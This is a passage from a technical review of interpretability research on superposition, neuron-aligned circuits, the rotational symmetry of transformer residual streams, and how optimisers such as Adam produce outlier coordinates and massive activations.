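where M is the identity minus the Gram matrix of the 100 directions. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. It also disappeared when they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. Making the entries of a random M larger increased the advantage, up to a typical size of about 0.03. The trained neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 dimensions that M favoured most. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the trained network, since weights they derived from M alone beat the baseline but did not match it.

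The limit on linear decoders explains why the clean task offered no advantage. Each output of these networks is a weighted sum of 50 neuron values, with no activation function applied. If the 100 targets are uncorrelated and have equal variance, these sums can account for at most half the total variance, whatever the neurons compute. Computing 50 features perfectly already reaches that limit, apart from an adjustment for the average value of the other 50. If each feature is active 2 percent of the time, that adjustment reduces the squared error by less than 1 percent. The matrix M makes the targets correlated, so some combinations of outputs vary more than others, and a network can reduce its error by concentrating on them.

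The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues had a ReLU on its outputs, so this limit did not apply and the network could learn superposition under squared error. A network with linear outputs gains almost nothing from superposition.

The result changes with the error measure. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and trained the network on the average fourth power of its errors. Suppose a network can either get one feature right and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.75. The average squared error is 0.5 in the first case and 0.56 in the second, so squared error favours dropping a feature. The average fourth power is 0.5 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, so this measure favours sharing capacity between the two features.

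The network trained on squared error again handled half the features and ignored the rest. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used the fourth power of the error instead, the network handled all 100 about equally well, and every other exponent they tried above 2 had the same effect. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When they moved the values that one feature produced in its neurons to another feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the other feature's, so the set of neurons identifies the feature.

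They then built simplified networks with only three adjustable numbers: one for the weights between a feature and its own neurons, one for all other input weights, and one for the scale of the output. When a simplified network used the trained network's choice of neurons, its loss was within 13 percent of the trained network's. A network that ignored half the features had 28 times the loss. The learned arrangement resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, although their theorems concern yes-or-no features.

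Whether this network computes 100 features with 50 neurons depends on the error measure. It does by the fourth-power measure, but by squared error it is worse than the network that drops half of the features. Shi and colleagues report that its outputs reach about 81 percent of their proper size. With linear outputs and 50 neurons, the total squared error for a single active feature of size 1 must then average at least 0.69, compared with 0.5 for the simpler strategy. Most of that error comes from false readings on the other 99 outputs, which can be as small as 0.08 each and become negligible when raised to the fourth power.

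The result is also mixed under the overlap definition. A linear decoder recovers the 100 computed values with an average R² of at most one half, so they can't all meet a strict tolerance. A decoder that discards small readings should do much better, which would make this a case of non-linear superposition.

Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers, so the disagreement is more a series of corrections than a dispute between camps. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a separate study of the all-pairs AND task, raises a more general difficulty. Computation in superposition is hard to distinguish from compressed computation when the hidden layer is narrower than the input, as it is in all the networks just described except the small absolute-value example. Features have to share neurons to get through such a layer, even if the computation would not require it.

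### Neurons in trained language models

Evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody has a complete list of their features. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues examined 4,096 candidate features in a 512-neuron layer, but these support the counting definitions only if most of them are genuine and distinct. Their work also encouraged the view that neurons are a poor unit for understanding a model and that researchers should use autoencoder latents instead.

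In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged that view. They looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for a model's behaviour on a task, in Llama 3.1 8B. In one set of tasks, the model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". To test a circuit, they kept its components at their real values and set all the others to their averages. If the circuit is good, the model still prefers the right verb, and it loses that preference when only the circuit's components are set to their averages.

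About 200 neurons, counting a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it is used, were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly. Circuits made of autoencoder latents were no smaller. Earlier studies had favoured autoencoders partly because they compared latents with the coordinates of the MLP's output, after W_out, instead of with its neurons. Circuits in those coordinates were about 100 times as large as circuits of neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the neurons have a privileged basis and the outputs do not. A single neuron usually writes to many output coordinates, so a computation that involves few neurons can look spread out after W_out. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by adopting a better method of estimating each neuron's influence.

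When a question required two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from the city to its state. Changing these neurons' values changed the model's answer.

Sparse circuits are evidence about whether features align with neurons. They count against the idea that the features used in these tasks are spread thinly over most of the neurons, but they don't show that each neuron has only one feature. For example, a neuron that responds to both plural subjects and Korean text would appear to have a single purpose if it were tested only on English sentences. Sparse circuits are therefore compatible with a layer that represents many more features than it has neurons.

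Other findings suggest that some features use a few neurons rather than one. Hänni and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gurnee and co-authors, which found that small sets of neurons represented some two-word phrases that no single neuron represented. Checking whether a neuron's strongest activations share a theme is a weaker test. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and co-authors in which random directions showed coherent themes about as often as neurons did. A neuron with one primary feature would also pass this test, even if it had many secondary features.

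Researchers can make neurons easier to interpret by changing how they train the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections. Their circuits often contain neurons that match natural concepts, but sparser weights make the models less capable. We would expect this loss if neurons in ordinary models are polysemantic because sharing improves performance, but limiting connections could also reduce capability for other reasons. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, reports a replication in which the procedure for isolating these circuits appeared to misrepresent how the models work. These results concern specially trained models, so they don't show how many features share a neuron in an ordinary one.

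If a large network reliably dedicated a neuron to each important feature, two networks trained from different random weights should have similar neurons, apart from their order. Brown and colleagues tested this in image classifiers by pairing the neurons of two networks so that their activations matched as closely as possible. The match hardly improved as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

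Brown and colleagues conclude that averaging the weights of two networks does less harm in wide networks because they tolerate noise better, not because their neurons are more alike. Earlier studies had seemed to suggest that the neurons were more alike. Researchers had reordered one network's neurons to match another's before averaging the weights, and for wide networks the averaged model still worked well on simple images. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also becomes less harmful with width when the neurons aren't reordered, and even when one of the two networks is random.

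Two networks' neurons can match poorly without either network being in superposition, because both could represent the same features at different angles to their neurons, or each could dedicate neurons to different features. A poor match does make it harder to define a feature as something to which a large network reliably dedicates a neuron, at least for networks of the sizes tested. The early layers seem to partly determine which features a network's neurons represent, since copying just the first two blocks of one network into another and freezing them made the later neurons of the two networks match much more closely.

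## Superposition in the residual stream

A rotated copy of a model computes the same function, so the polysemanticity of a residual stream coordinate reflects only the choice of coordinates. Rotation does not change whether the model has more features than d_model, the width of the residual stream.

One version of polysemanticity does survive rotation. It holds when every rotated copy of the stream has a coordinate that responds to more than one feature. This happens exactly when at least two feature directions are not orthogonal. If some copy has at most one feature per coordinate, no two features share a coordinate, so their inner products are all zero. Conversely, if all the feature directions are orthogonal, we can rotate the stream until each has its own axis. A stream with more features than dimensions is therefore polysemantic in this sense, but so is a three-dimensional stream with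 just two features 60 degrees apart.

### Vocabulary size and width

Token embeddings are the clearest case of the residual stream having to represent more items than it has dimensions. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model has 65 tokens for each of its 4,096 dimensions. The GPT-2-sized models that Oskin (2026) trained in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* have the same ratio, with 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions.

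There would be 65 features per dimension only if each token had its own feature. A token's vector could instead be a sum of features that many tokens share. For example, the vector for "cats" might combine a feature for cats with one for plurals.

In an extreme case, nineteen yes-or-no features would be enough to distinguish all 266,440 of the model's tokens, because they have 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations. Suppose each token has its own combination, and the features have orthogonal directions of length 1. If each token's vector is the sum of these directions, with a plus sign for yes and a minus sign for no, then all the token vectors are different and 4,077 dimensions remain unused.

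The same vectors would also work as an unembedding. A token's vector has an inner product of 19 with itself and at most 17 with any other token's vector, so the correct token always gets the highest score. The model could read and predict every token without putting the nineteen features in superposition.

Counting each token as a feature would still give 266,440 features in nineteen dimensions, just as counting colour-shape combinations gave more features than counting colours and shapes separately. The size of the vocabulary proves that the token vectors cannot all be orthogonal, but it does not show which of these lists of features the model uses.

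### Overlap and width in trained models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treated tokens as features and asked whether their overlap could explain why wider language models have lower loss. They began with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, using 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions.

They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay. Ordinary weight decay made the network drop rare features. A reversed version, which pulled every feature direction towards length 1, made it keep them all.

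When the network dropped features, most of its loss came from them. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss should fall as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by 13 percent. When the network kept every feature, the loss came from interference, and doubling the width roughly halved it. This held whether the frequencies fell exponentially, as a power law or linearly, with fitted exponents for loss against width of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 respectively. The loss fell faster only when a few features were much more common than the rest.

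The halving follows from the bound on overlaps derived earlier. When n is much larger than m, the mean squared overlap of n vectors of length 1 is at least about 1/m. This predicts a value of 0.0013 for a width of 768 and 0.00024 for a width of 4,096.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four families of language models (OPT, Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia) with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They rescaled every token's vector in each model's unembedding matrix to length 1 and calculated the inner product of every pair. The mean squared overlap roughly followed 1/m, but they call the data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them.

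They did fit the models' loss, using the formula

L = C/m^a + L_0

where C and a are the same for all the models, and L_0 depends on the model family and the text used for evaluation. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that the toy model predicts under strong superposition. In the same text, token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent near 1. If models simply dropped rare tokens, as in the toy model without superposition, their loss should have fallen much more slowly with width.

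The loss therefore supports an account based on overlap, but the wider models in these families are also deeper. Liu and colleagues could not measure the effect of depth separately, so they assume that it reduces the loss at a similar rate. They also mention another toy model in which loss falls as 1/m because a wider network averages out more noise, but they think it applies mainly to overparameterized networks.

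The overlap measurement is weaker evidence than the loss, because random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. An untrained unembedding matrix filled with random numbers would pass the same test. The measurement does rule out the code with nineteen features, whose mean squared overlap would be about 1/19, or 0.05, at any width. But if a model had 4,096 orthogonal features and represented each token by adding or subtracting each feature at random, the token vectors would have the predicted overlap even though none of the features overlapped. The measurement supports the claim that token vectors spread over most of the available dimensions.

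Liu and colleagues also infer strong superposition because no token's vector has a length near zero and tokens far outnumber dimensions. The nineteen-feature code has both properties too.

Two models that use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding can make identical predictions and still have different mean overlaps between their unembedding vectors. Adding the same vector to all of a model's unembedding vectors changes every token's score by the same amount, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but can change the overlaps. For instance, adding (0, 1) to the opposite vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) gives (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are orthogonal.

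### Features from one training run in another

Most features of interest are not tokens, and researchers usually look for them with sparse autoencoders. The number of latents in an autoencoder is not a count of the model's features, so a more useful test is whether the same latents work in a second model trained from different random starting weights. If the latents correspond to something that training reliably produces, they should reappear in the second model, up to a rotation.

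In the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026), an independent researcher, ran this test on nine public copies of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random seed. The residual stream has 512 dimensions, and the autoencoders had eight latents per dimension. An autoencoder trained on one seed usually failed on the others. In the later layers, its explained variance (R²) was negative, meaning its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation.

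McCann then ran the same text through both models and used a method called orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation that brought the second model's activations closest to the first's. After this rotation, the first model's autoencoder explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance in the second model's activations. This fits the symmetry argument, since nothing in the architecture would make two training runs produce the same axes.

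High explained variance does not show that the two models share features, though. McCann also studied a much smaller transformer trained on sequences of brackets. Its autoencoders explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance in random noise that had the same mean and covariance as the real activations but no sparse features. A rotation that aligned the covariances of two models could therefore restore good reconstruction even if their features were different.

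A better test is whether individual latents respond to the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a latent's activity in the two models was between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the layer. The fitted rotation raised it to between 0.25 and 0.44. The share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8 percent to between 15 and 51 percent. Some features seem to transfer, but a rotation leaves much of the difference between the models unexplained.

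The result also does not show that the models are rotated copies of each other. That would require a single rotation for the whole stream, but McCann fitted a separate one at each of seven places in the model.

Oskin found more direct evidence that independently trained models differ by more than a rotation of the residual stream. He took two 12-layer models trained from different seeds and rotated one so that their unembeddings matched as well as possible. If the models had been rotated copies of each other, this would have aligned everything else too. But the directions representing the same concepts in the middle layers were still 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for random orientations and about 20 for repeated measurements within one model.

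### Are the rotations uniformly random?

McCann makes the stronger claim that the fitted rotations are uniformly random, meaning that every orientation is equally likely. If true, this would suggest that training gives no coordinate of the stream a special role.

The first piece of evidence is the distance between each fitted rotation R and the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector in place. It satisfies

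||R − I||_F² = 2m − 2 tr(R)

where tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation this sum is close to zero, so with m = 512 the distance should be about √1024 = 32. McCann's average was 31.99. But many rotations that are far from random also have a zero diagonal. If we group the coordinates into pairs and turn each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a), the distance is exactly 32.

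McCann also examined the eigenvalues of the fitted rotations, which give the angles through which each rotation turns different planes. The angles were spread almost evenly around the circle, as they are for a large random rotation. This rules out the 90-degree turns, but not a rotation that moves every coordinate one place along and flips the sign of the last one, because that rotation's eigenvalues are also evenly spaced.

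A third check, the distance to the nearest reordering of the coordinates, would detect this example, but the same rotation written in other axes would pass all three. Uniformity is a property of a whole collection of rotations, and McCann's 56 rotations come from only eight pairs of models, all of which include the same seed.

The statistical test on the eigenvalues gave a p-value of about 1.000. We would expect a p-value near 1 from many kinds of rotation, because the test assumes independent values and the eigenvalues of a random rotation are more evenly spaced than independent values would be. The result is therefore not evidence of unusually strong agreement.

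These checks could also miss a few special coordinates. If a rotation left one coordinate in place and mixed the other 511 at random, its distance from the identity would be about 31.97, well within the range of 31.94 to 32.03 that covers most of McCann's results. The distance can detect bases that are broadly related, since an early and a late checkpoint of the same Pythia model gave only 16.8.

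Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Before any rotation, 99 percent or more of the directions in one seed's dictionary had a match in another's with a cosine above 0.5, at least in the intermediate layers. The best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the directions were unrelated, the best match among 4,096 in a 512-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.16.

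If one model's activations are a rotated version of another's, the dictionary directions that reconstruct them should be rotated as well. This conflicts with McCann's explanation that the dictionaries agree and only the encoders, which compute the latents, read from rotated axes.

The autoencoders may have started from the same random directions and barely changed during training. Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders kept close to their starting directions can still score well, so good reconstruction would not rule out this possibility. For now, the experiments support only the claim that independently trained models use largely unrelated axes.

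### Privileged directions without a privileged basis

The architecture gives no coordinate of the residual stream a special role, but a trained model does not treat all directions alike. The unembedding reads the stream along one direction for each token. Each MLP neuron reads along a row of W_in and writes along a column of W_out.

The directions that a transformer's components read from and write to in the residual stream are privileged, but they don't form a privileged basis. A basis for the residual stream of Apertus 8B has 4,096 directions. The model's 688,128 neurons alone have 1,376,256 reading and writing directions, or 336 per dimension, so most of them must overlap with others.

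The weights determine these directions, so they rotate with the stream. A change of axes can therefore change whether a feature lies along the first coordinate, but not whether it raises the score of the token "Lisbon".

The symmetry test normally lets us adjust every matrix that reads from the stream, so freezing the unembedding changes its result. If the frozen vectors span the whole stream, any rotation other than the identity changes some token's score. The model then has fixed directions for its tokens and no rotational symmetry, but no set of axes has become special.

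Oskin uses the unembedding as a fixed reference of this kind. His models use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. We can still rotate the whole stream, because the embedding and unembedding then rotate together. But if we insert a rotation halfway through the network, the later weights can fully compensate for it only if the unembedding rotates too, and then it would no longer match the embedding.

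McCann's bracket models show how fixed weights can hold part of a stream in place. In one group, all the models had the same frozen embedding and output weights. The rotations fitted between their inner layers were 9.4 to 10.7 from the identity, compared with 11.3 for a random rotation in 64 dimensions. By the formula above, leaving roughly 7 to 20 dimensions in place and mixing the rest at random would give the same distances. For models that shared no weights, the equivalent number of dimensions left in place was at most 6.

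To test whether the unembedding's directions matter in the middle of a network, Oskin rotated the values, the vectors that attention moves between tokens, by 10 degrees, either towards the directions that the unembedding reads or in a random direction. On average across five models, rotating towards the unembedding's directions raised the loss 64 times as much as rotating randomly. When each token kept its own altered value instead of mixing it with those of other tokens, the ratio was only 1.05.

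Oskin's explanation is that attention averages information from several tokens. If that information lay along the output directions, the average would mix predictions meant for different positions. The models have only 125 million parameters, and four of the nine training runs failed and were left out. Even so, the comparison with random rotations is good evidence that these models use some directions of the residual stream differently from others.

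Oskin goes further and describes much of the intermediate content as invisible to the unembedding. Taken literally, this would require content orthogonal to all 50,257 token vectors, and none exists if those vectors span the 768-dimensional stream, as one would expect. He measured the angle between the token scores that a layer's contribution would produce and the model's final scores. For attention, this angle was between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. A contribution at a right angle does not favour the final prediction overall, but it can still change the scores of individual tokens.

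The unembedding shows only what a direction would do if the model stopped at that layer, but later layers may transform it before the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which accounts for those layers, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). According to Bownds's summary, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's average causal effect on the model's eventual outputs across many contexts, and uses this to identify concepts that the model is ready to put into words.

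A Jacobian J is a matrix of derivatives that here measure how much each output changes when we slightly change each coordinate of the stream. If we rotate the stream by Q, the Jacobian becomes JQ^T, so directions read from its rows also rotate by Q. Researchers can therefore look for the directions that most affect a model's outputs without first choosing coordinates.

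## Residual coordinates that stand out after training

The architecture treats all coordinates of the residual stream alike, but in many trained transformers a few of them hold much larger values than the rest. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and Van Schijndel with first identifying such coordinates, in GPT-2 in 2021. In 2022, researchers found that these coordinates were a serious obstacle to compressing large models.

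In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to run language models with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. A common method scales a list of numbers so that the largest becomes 127, then rounds each one to a whole number. If one number is 20 times larger than any other, the others end up between −6 and 6, so they can take only 13 different values.

Outliers of up to this size appeared repeatedly in the same coordinates of the activations that enter the attention and MLP layers. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outliers across all layers, but these fell in only six coordinates. No model with up to 13 billion parameters had more than seven such coordinates.

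The models' predictions depended heavily on the outlier coordinates. When Dettmers and colleagues set these coordinates to zero, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose by 600 to 1,000 percent, so the loss rose by about 1.9 to 2.4. Setting seven random coordinates to zero raised perplexity by only 0.1 percent.

If the axes were arbitrary, we would expect a large feature to be spread over many coordinates rather than concentrated in one. In a stream with 1,280 dimensions, a random direction of length 1 has coordinates with a typical size of 1/√1280, or about 0.028. A feature with a value of 100 would change each coordinate by about 2.8.

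In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model of this width. They counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. Over 131,072 tokens of test text, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with at least one outlier. Dettmers and colleagues found fewer such coordinates in much larger models, partly because they counted a coordinate only if it had outliers in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6 percent of token positions.

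### The kurtosis test

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues also used kurtosis, which needs no threshold. Earlier we used kurtosis to describe how one feature varies across inputs. Here it describes how the coordinates of a single activation vary. We treat the 1,280 coordinates of one token's activation as a sample of 1,280 numbers with average x̄, and calculate

kurtosis = average of (x_i − x̄)⁴ / (average of (x_i − x̄)²)²

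If the axes are arbitrary, the kurtosis of an activation's coordinates should be close to 3, the value for a normal distribution. A standard way to choose a random direction is to draw every coordinate from the same normal distribution and then rescale the vector, so the coordinates of a random feature direction look like a sample from a normal distribution. They still do after we multiply the direction by the feature's value and add any number of other features in random directions.

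A single large coordinate is enough to raise the kurtosis far above 3. If 1,279 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and the last one is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the large value over all the coordinates and brings the kurtosis back to about 3. Elhage and colleagues saw the same drop in their trained model, where the average kurtosis was far above 3 until they rotated the activations.

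An average kurtosis above 3 shows that the axes stand out, but an average of 3 can occur whether or not they do. Elhage and colleagues point out that features with normally distributed values would produce a kurtosis of 3. The test would then detect nothing, even if every coordinate held its own feature, perfectly aligned to the axis. They think this is unlikely because many features are probably sparse. Alignment can also push the kurtosis below 3. If every coordinate were always 1 or −1, equally often, the kurtosis would be 1.

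### Normalisation and rounding

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause because its gains and mean subtraction both depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a form of RMSNorm that has one learned scale for the whole vector, so that it commutes with every rotation. The new model performed as well as the original, but its activations had, if anything, more extreme values. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, removed the learned scale as well, and this model had the highest kurtosis of all the normalised models they compared.

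Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store each number with limited precision, and in a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 comes out as 2,048. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that a network might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the trained model's residual stream and weights, which mixed the outliers into all 1,280 coordinates. The original model had a test loss of about 3.02 nats. Rotation tended to increase the loss very slightly, by much less than the differences between models trained from different random seeds. The trained model therefore did not depend on having its large values in separate coordinates.

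This result conflicts with a claim in a 2026 forum post by Guda, who accepts that rotating the stream and the weights together should preserve the function but writes that this is "not the way trained models work". Guda cites the unusual coordinates that Elhage and colleagues found as evidence. But the model that was rotated to get the result above had such coordinates too, so they are compatible with the symmetry.

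Guda's own experiments instead rotated the activations within a small subspace, about 70 percent of the way through each model, and left the later weights unchanged. In one experiment, the subspace contained the directions that varied most between prompts, apart from the direction of the predicted token. Rotating it changed the first generated token for 64 percent of prompts. Rotating a random 12-dimensional subspace left the text unchanged for about 23 tokens on average.

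These results show only that later layers use some directions more than others. They don't rule out rotating a trained model, because the weights were not rotated too.

### Training with rotations between layers

Rounding could still matter during training, when gradients also vary greatly in size. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. Each layer rotated the stream before reading it and rotated its output before adding it back. The rotations didn't limit what the models could compute, because ordinary weight matrices could absorb them.

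One model used the same rotation everywhere, so all its layers shared one set of axes, which differed from the residual stream's. The other used a different rotation for every read and write, so no two layers shared axes. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, and both had a residual stream kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

The model with the shared rotation still had outliers. Elhage and colleagues looked at its activations just after the rotation, in the axes that the MLPs used, and found values about as extreme as in the original model. With independent rotations, only small traces of the outliers remained, mostly in the early layers.

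The outliers therefore follow the axes in which the layers store their weights, rather than the axes of the residual stream that connects the layers. They also seem to emerge only when many layers share the same axes. Since both models trained well, the alignment of large values with the coordinates appears to be a side effect of training rather than something the network needs.

### How Adam breaks the symmetry

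After ruling out the other suspects, Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed the Adam optimiser, but they acknowledged that an unidentified mechanism might also contribute. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: g, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It then changes the weight by

−η g / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

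Rotating the axes changes the direction of Adam's first step, as we saw, and it can also change how far the weights move over many steps. Suppose the gradient for two weights alternates between (1.01, 0.99) and (−0.99, −1.01). These mostly cancel, leaving an average of (0.01, −0.01). Both weights have an average squared gradient of about 1, so Adam moves each by roughly 0.01η per step on average, in opposite directions.

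If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that they lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), the large alternating part of the gradient lies entirely on one axis. On the other axis, the gradient is always 0.014, so its root mean square is also 0.014 and Adam takes a full step of size η. This step is about 70 times as far as Adam moved in the same direction before the rotation, although the loss and the weights are the same.

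*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports an experiment on a small matrix-recovery problem with this kind of rotational symmetry. Rotating the starting point changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size. It changed the results of gradient descent and scalar-Adam, a variant without Adam's separate scaling of each weight, only by rounding error. Reordering or flipping the axes did not affect Adam's result. Over twelve problem instances, rotation did not make Adam's solutions systematically better or worse.

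A more direct test for transformers is to change only the optimiser. In a 2024 replication, two researchers trained a 12-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories, first with Adam and then with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, whose updates don't depend on the choice of basis. The excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout training with SGD. The researchers used such a small model because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The result is strong evidence that Adam caused the outliers in this model, but it doesn't rule out further causes in larger ones.

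### Why large values form at all

The Adam optimizer's preference for particular axes explains how outliers can line up with coordinates, but not why some values become so large. He et al. found that the layers with the most extreme outliers were also those in which different inputs had very similar activations. They connected the two with an identity that splits the sum of squared inner products between the activations of all pairs of inputs into two terms. One term grows when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, and the other when different coordinates vary together.

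Suppose every input has the two-dimensional activation (1, 1). The two parts of the total are then equal. Rotating the activations to (1.41, 0) leaves the total unchanged, but all of it now comes from the outlier. Similar activations therefore make the total large, while the axes determine how much of it comes from outliers. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam favours the outlier part because it scales each weight separately and is inefficient at adjusting combinations of coordinates. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper studies image compression rather than language models.

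Normalisation also affects how large the outliers become. He et al. use a version of kurtosis that compares the typical size of each coordinate and equals 1 when all are the same size. This kurtosis rose above 600 in a standard 7-billion-parameter model trained with Adam. It stayed below 10 in a model of the same size that lacked the usual normalisation layers and had other changes to keep training stable.

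RMSNorm without gains commutes with every rotation, so it can influence whether some direction becomes very large, but not which axes the outliers follow. He and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation and Adam's separate scaling of each weight. Increasing Adam's ε also reduces outliers, because once ε is much larger than √v, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum. In the standard 7-billion-parameter model, a larger ε brought the peak below 10 but made training much slower.

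### Optimisers that treat directions alike

SGD is too slow for most language models, so researchers have looked for faster optimisers that do not produce outliers. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which applies Adam in a rotated basis and effectively eliminates the outliers. With a fixed rotation, an optimiser still privileges certain axes, but they are no longer the model's coordinates. The shared-rotation experiment showed that low kurtosis in the usual coordinates does not rule out large values along other axes.

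Other optimisers calculate the rotation from the gradient itself. Gong and colleagues write several of them in a common form. If G is the gradient of a weight matrix and R is a rotation calculated from G, the change in the weights is proportional to

−R f(R^T G)

where f may treat each coordinate differently. Suppose the matrix writes to the residual stream and we rotate the stream by Q. The gradient becomes QG, and if R comes from the directions in which the gradient varies most, it becomes QR. The input to f is then (QR)^T QG = R^T G, the same as before, so the whole update simply rotates by Q. The optimiser can scale coordinates separately without giving the model's own axes a special role.

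SOAP is an optimiser of this kind that uses Adam for f. In a 125-million-parameter model, He and colleagues found that switching from Adam to SOAP reduced their measure of kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and perplexity from 15.4 to 14.8. Optimising in rotated axes doesn't have to be slow. Gong and colleagues report that their optimiser, ARO, trains language models with up to 8 billion active parameters 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficiently as AdamW, the usual version of Adam.

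Muon, another member of this family, factors the gradient matrix as G = UΣV^T, where U and V contain orthogonal directions and Σ contains their strengths. It sets every strength to 1 and uses UV^T as the update. Rotating G to QG changes the update to QUV^T, so Muon's update rotates with the gradient too.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested whether Muon prevents outliers in models with 1.4 billion parameters. They also tried two changes to the architecture. One replaced RMSNorm's separate gains with a single scale. The other added a learned matrix after the token embeddings and another before the unembedding, so that large values in individual embedding coordinates could spread over the whole stream. After 100 billion tokens of training, Park and colleagues measured these values:

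| Optimiser | Single-scale norm | Embedding matrices | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | No | No | 1,575.12 |
| Muon throughout | No | No | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | No | Yes | 703.23 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Yes | No | 66.69 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Yes | Yes | 0.04 |

Changing the optimiser for the hidden layers alone barely helped. The symmetry argument suggests this is because the model still had a separate gain for each coordinate and Adam still trained the embeddings. Only the model that addressed both had an excess kurtosis near zero. Park and colleagues didn't include a model trained with Muon throughout that had a single-scale norm but no embedding matrices. If the symmetry argument is right, that model should also have almost no outliers.

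The combined method also worked over a trillion tokens of training. At 100 billion tokens, the model without outliers averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for the Adam model. So a model can learn to perform about as well without outlier coordinates, even though a finished model that has them may fail when we delete them.

### Massive activations

More recent work is often about massive activations, which overlap with outlier coordinates but occur at fewer tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as extreme, nearly constant values in a few fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token of a text or at delimiters such as full stops. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), they appear only in intermediate layers, and the affected coordinates become large together.

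Suppose a token has two coordinates with the value 1,000 and 4,094 with values around 1. RMSNorm divides everything by about 22, which leaves the large coordinates at about 45 and the rest near 0.05. Any other token with the same massive activations ends up with almost the same vector. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* argues that these nearly constant vectors make attention sinks possible. An attention sink is an uninformative token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention from later tokens.

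However, attention sinks don't need massive activations. Park and colleagues still found sinks in the model they had trained without outliers. Similarly, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that weakening the gradients that pass through attention's values suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces massive activations to particular MLP layers. When the value of a channel that the paper calls a gating channel passes a threshold, the MLP adds a vector that already has the shape of the massive activation. If the model were rotated, the weights that read the channel and write this vector would rotate with it, so the mechanism could work equally well in any axes. The symmetry argument does not explain why the vector has only a few large coordinates in the axes that training produced.

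Some changes to the architecture do not remove massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with 160 million and 290 million parameters that had a separate, protected part of the residual stream for their answers. A massive activation still appeared in that part, at the start token and in a fixed coordinate, and encouraging sparsity there made it stronger. This doesn't contradict the results of Park and colleagues, because the experiment changed what the stream had to carry, while they changed the optimiser and removed operations that depend on the axes.

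### Outliers and the number of features

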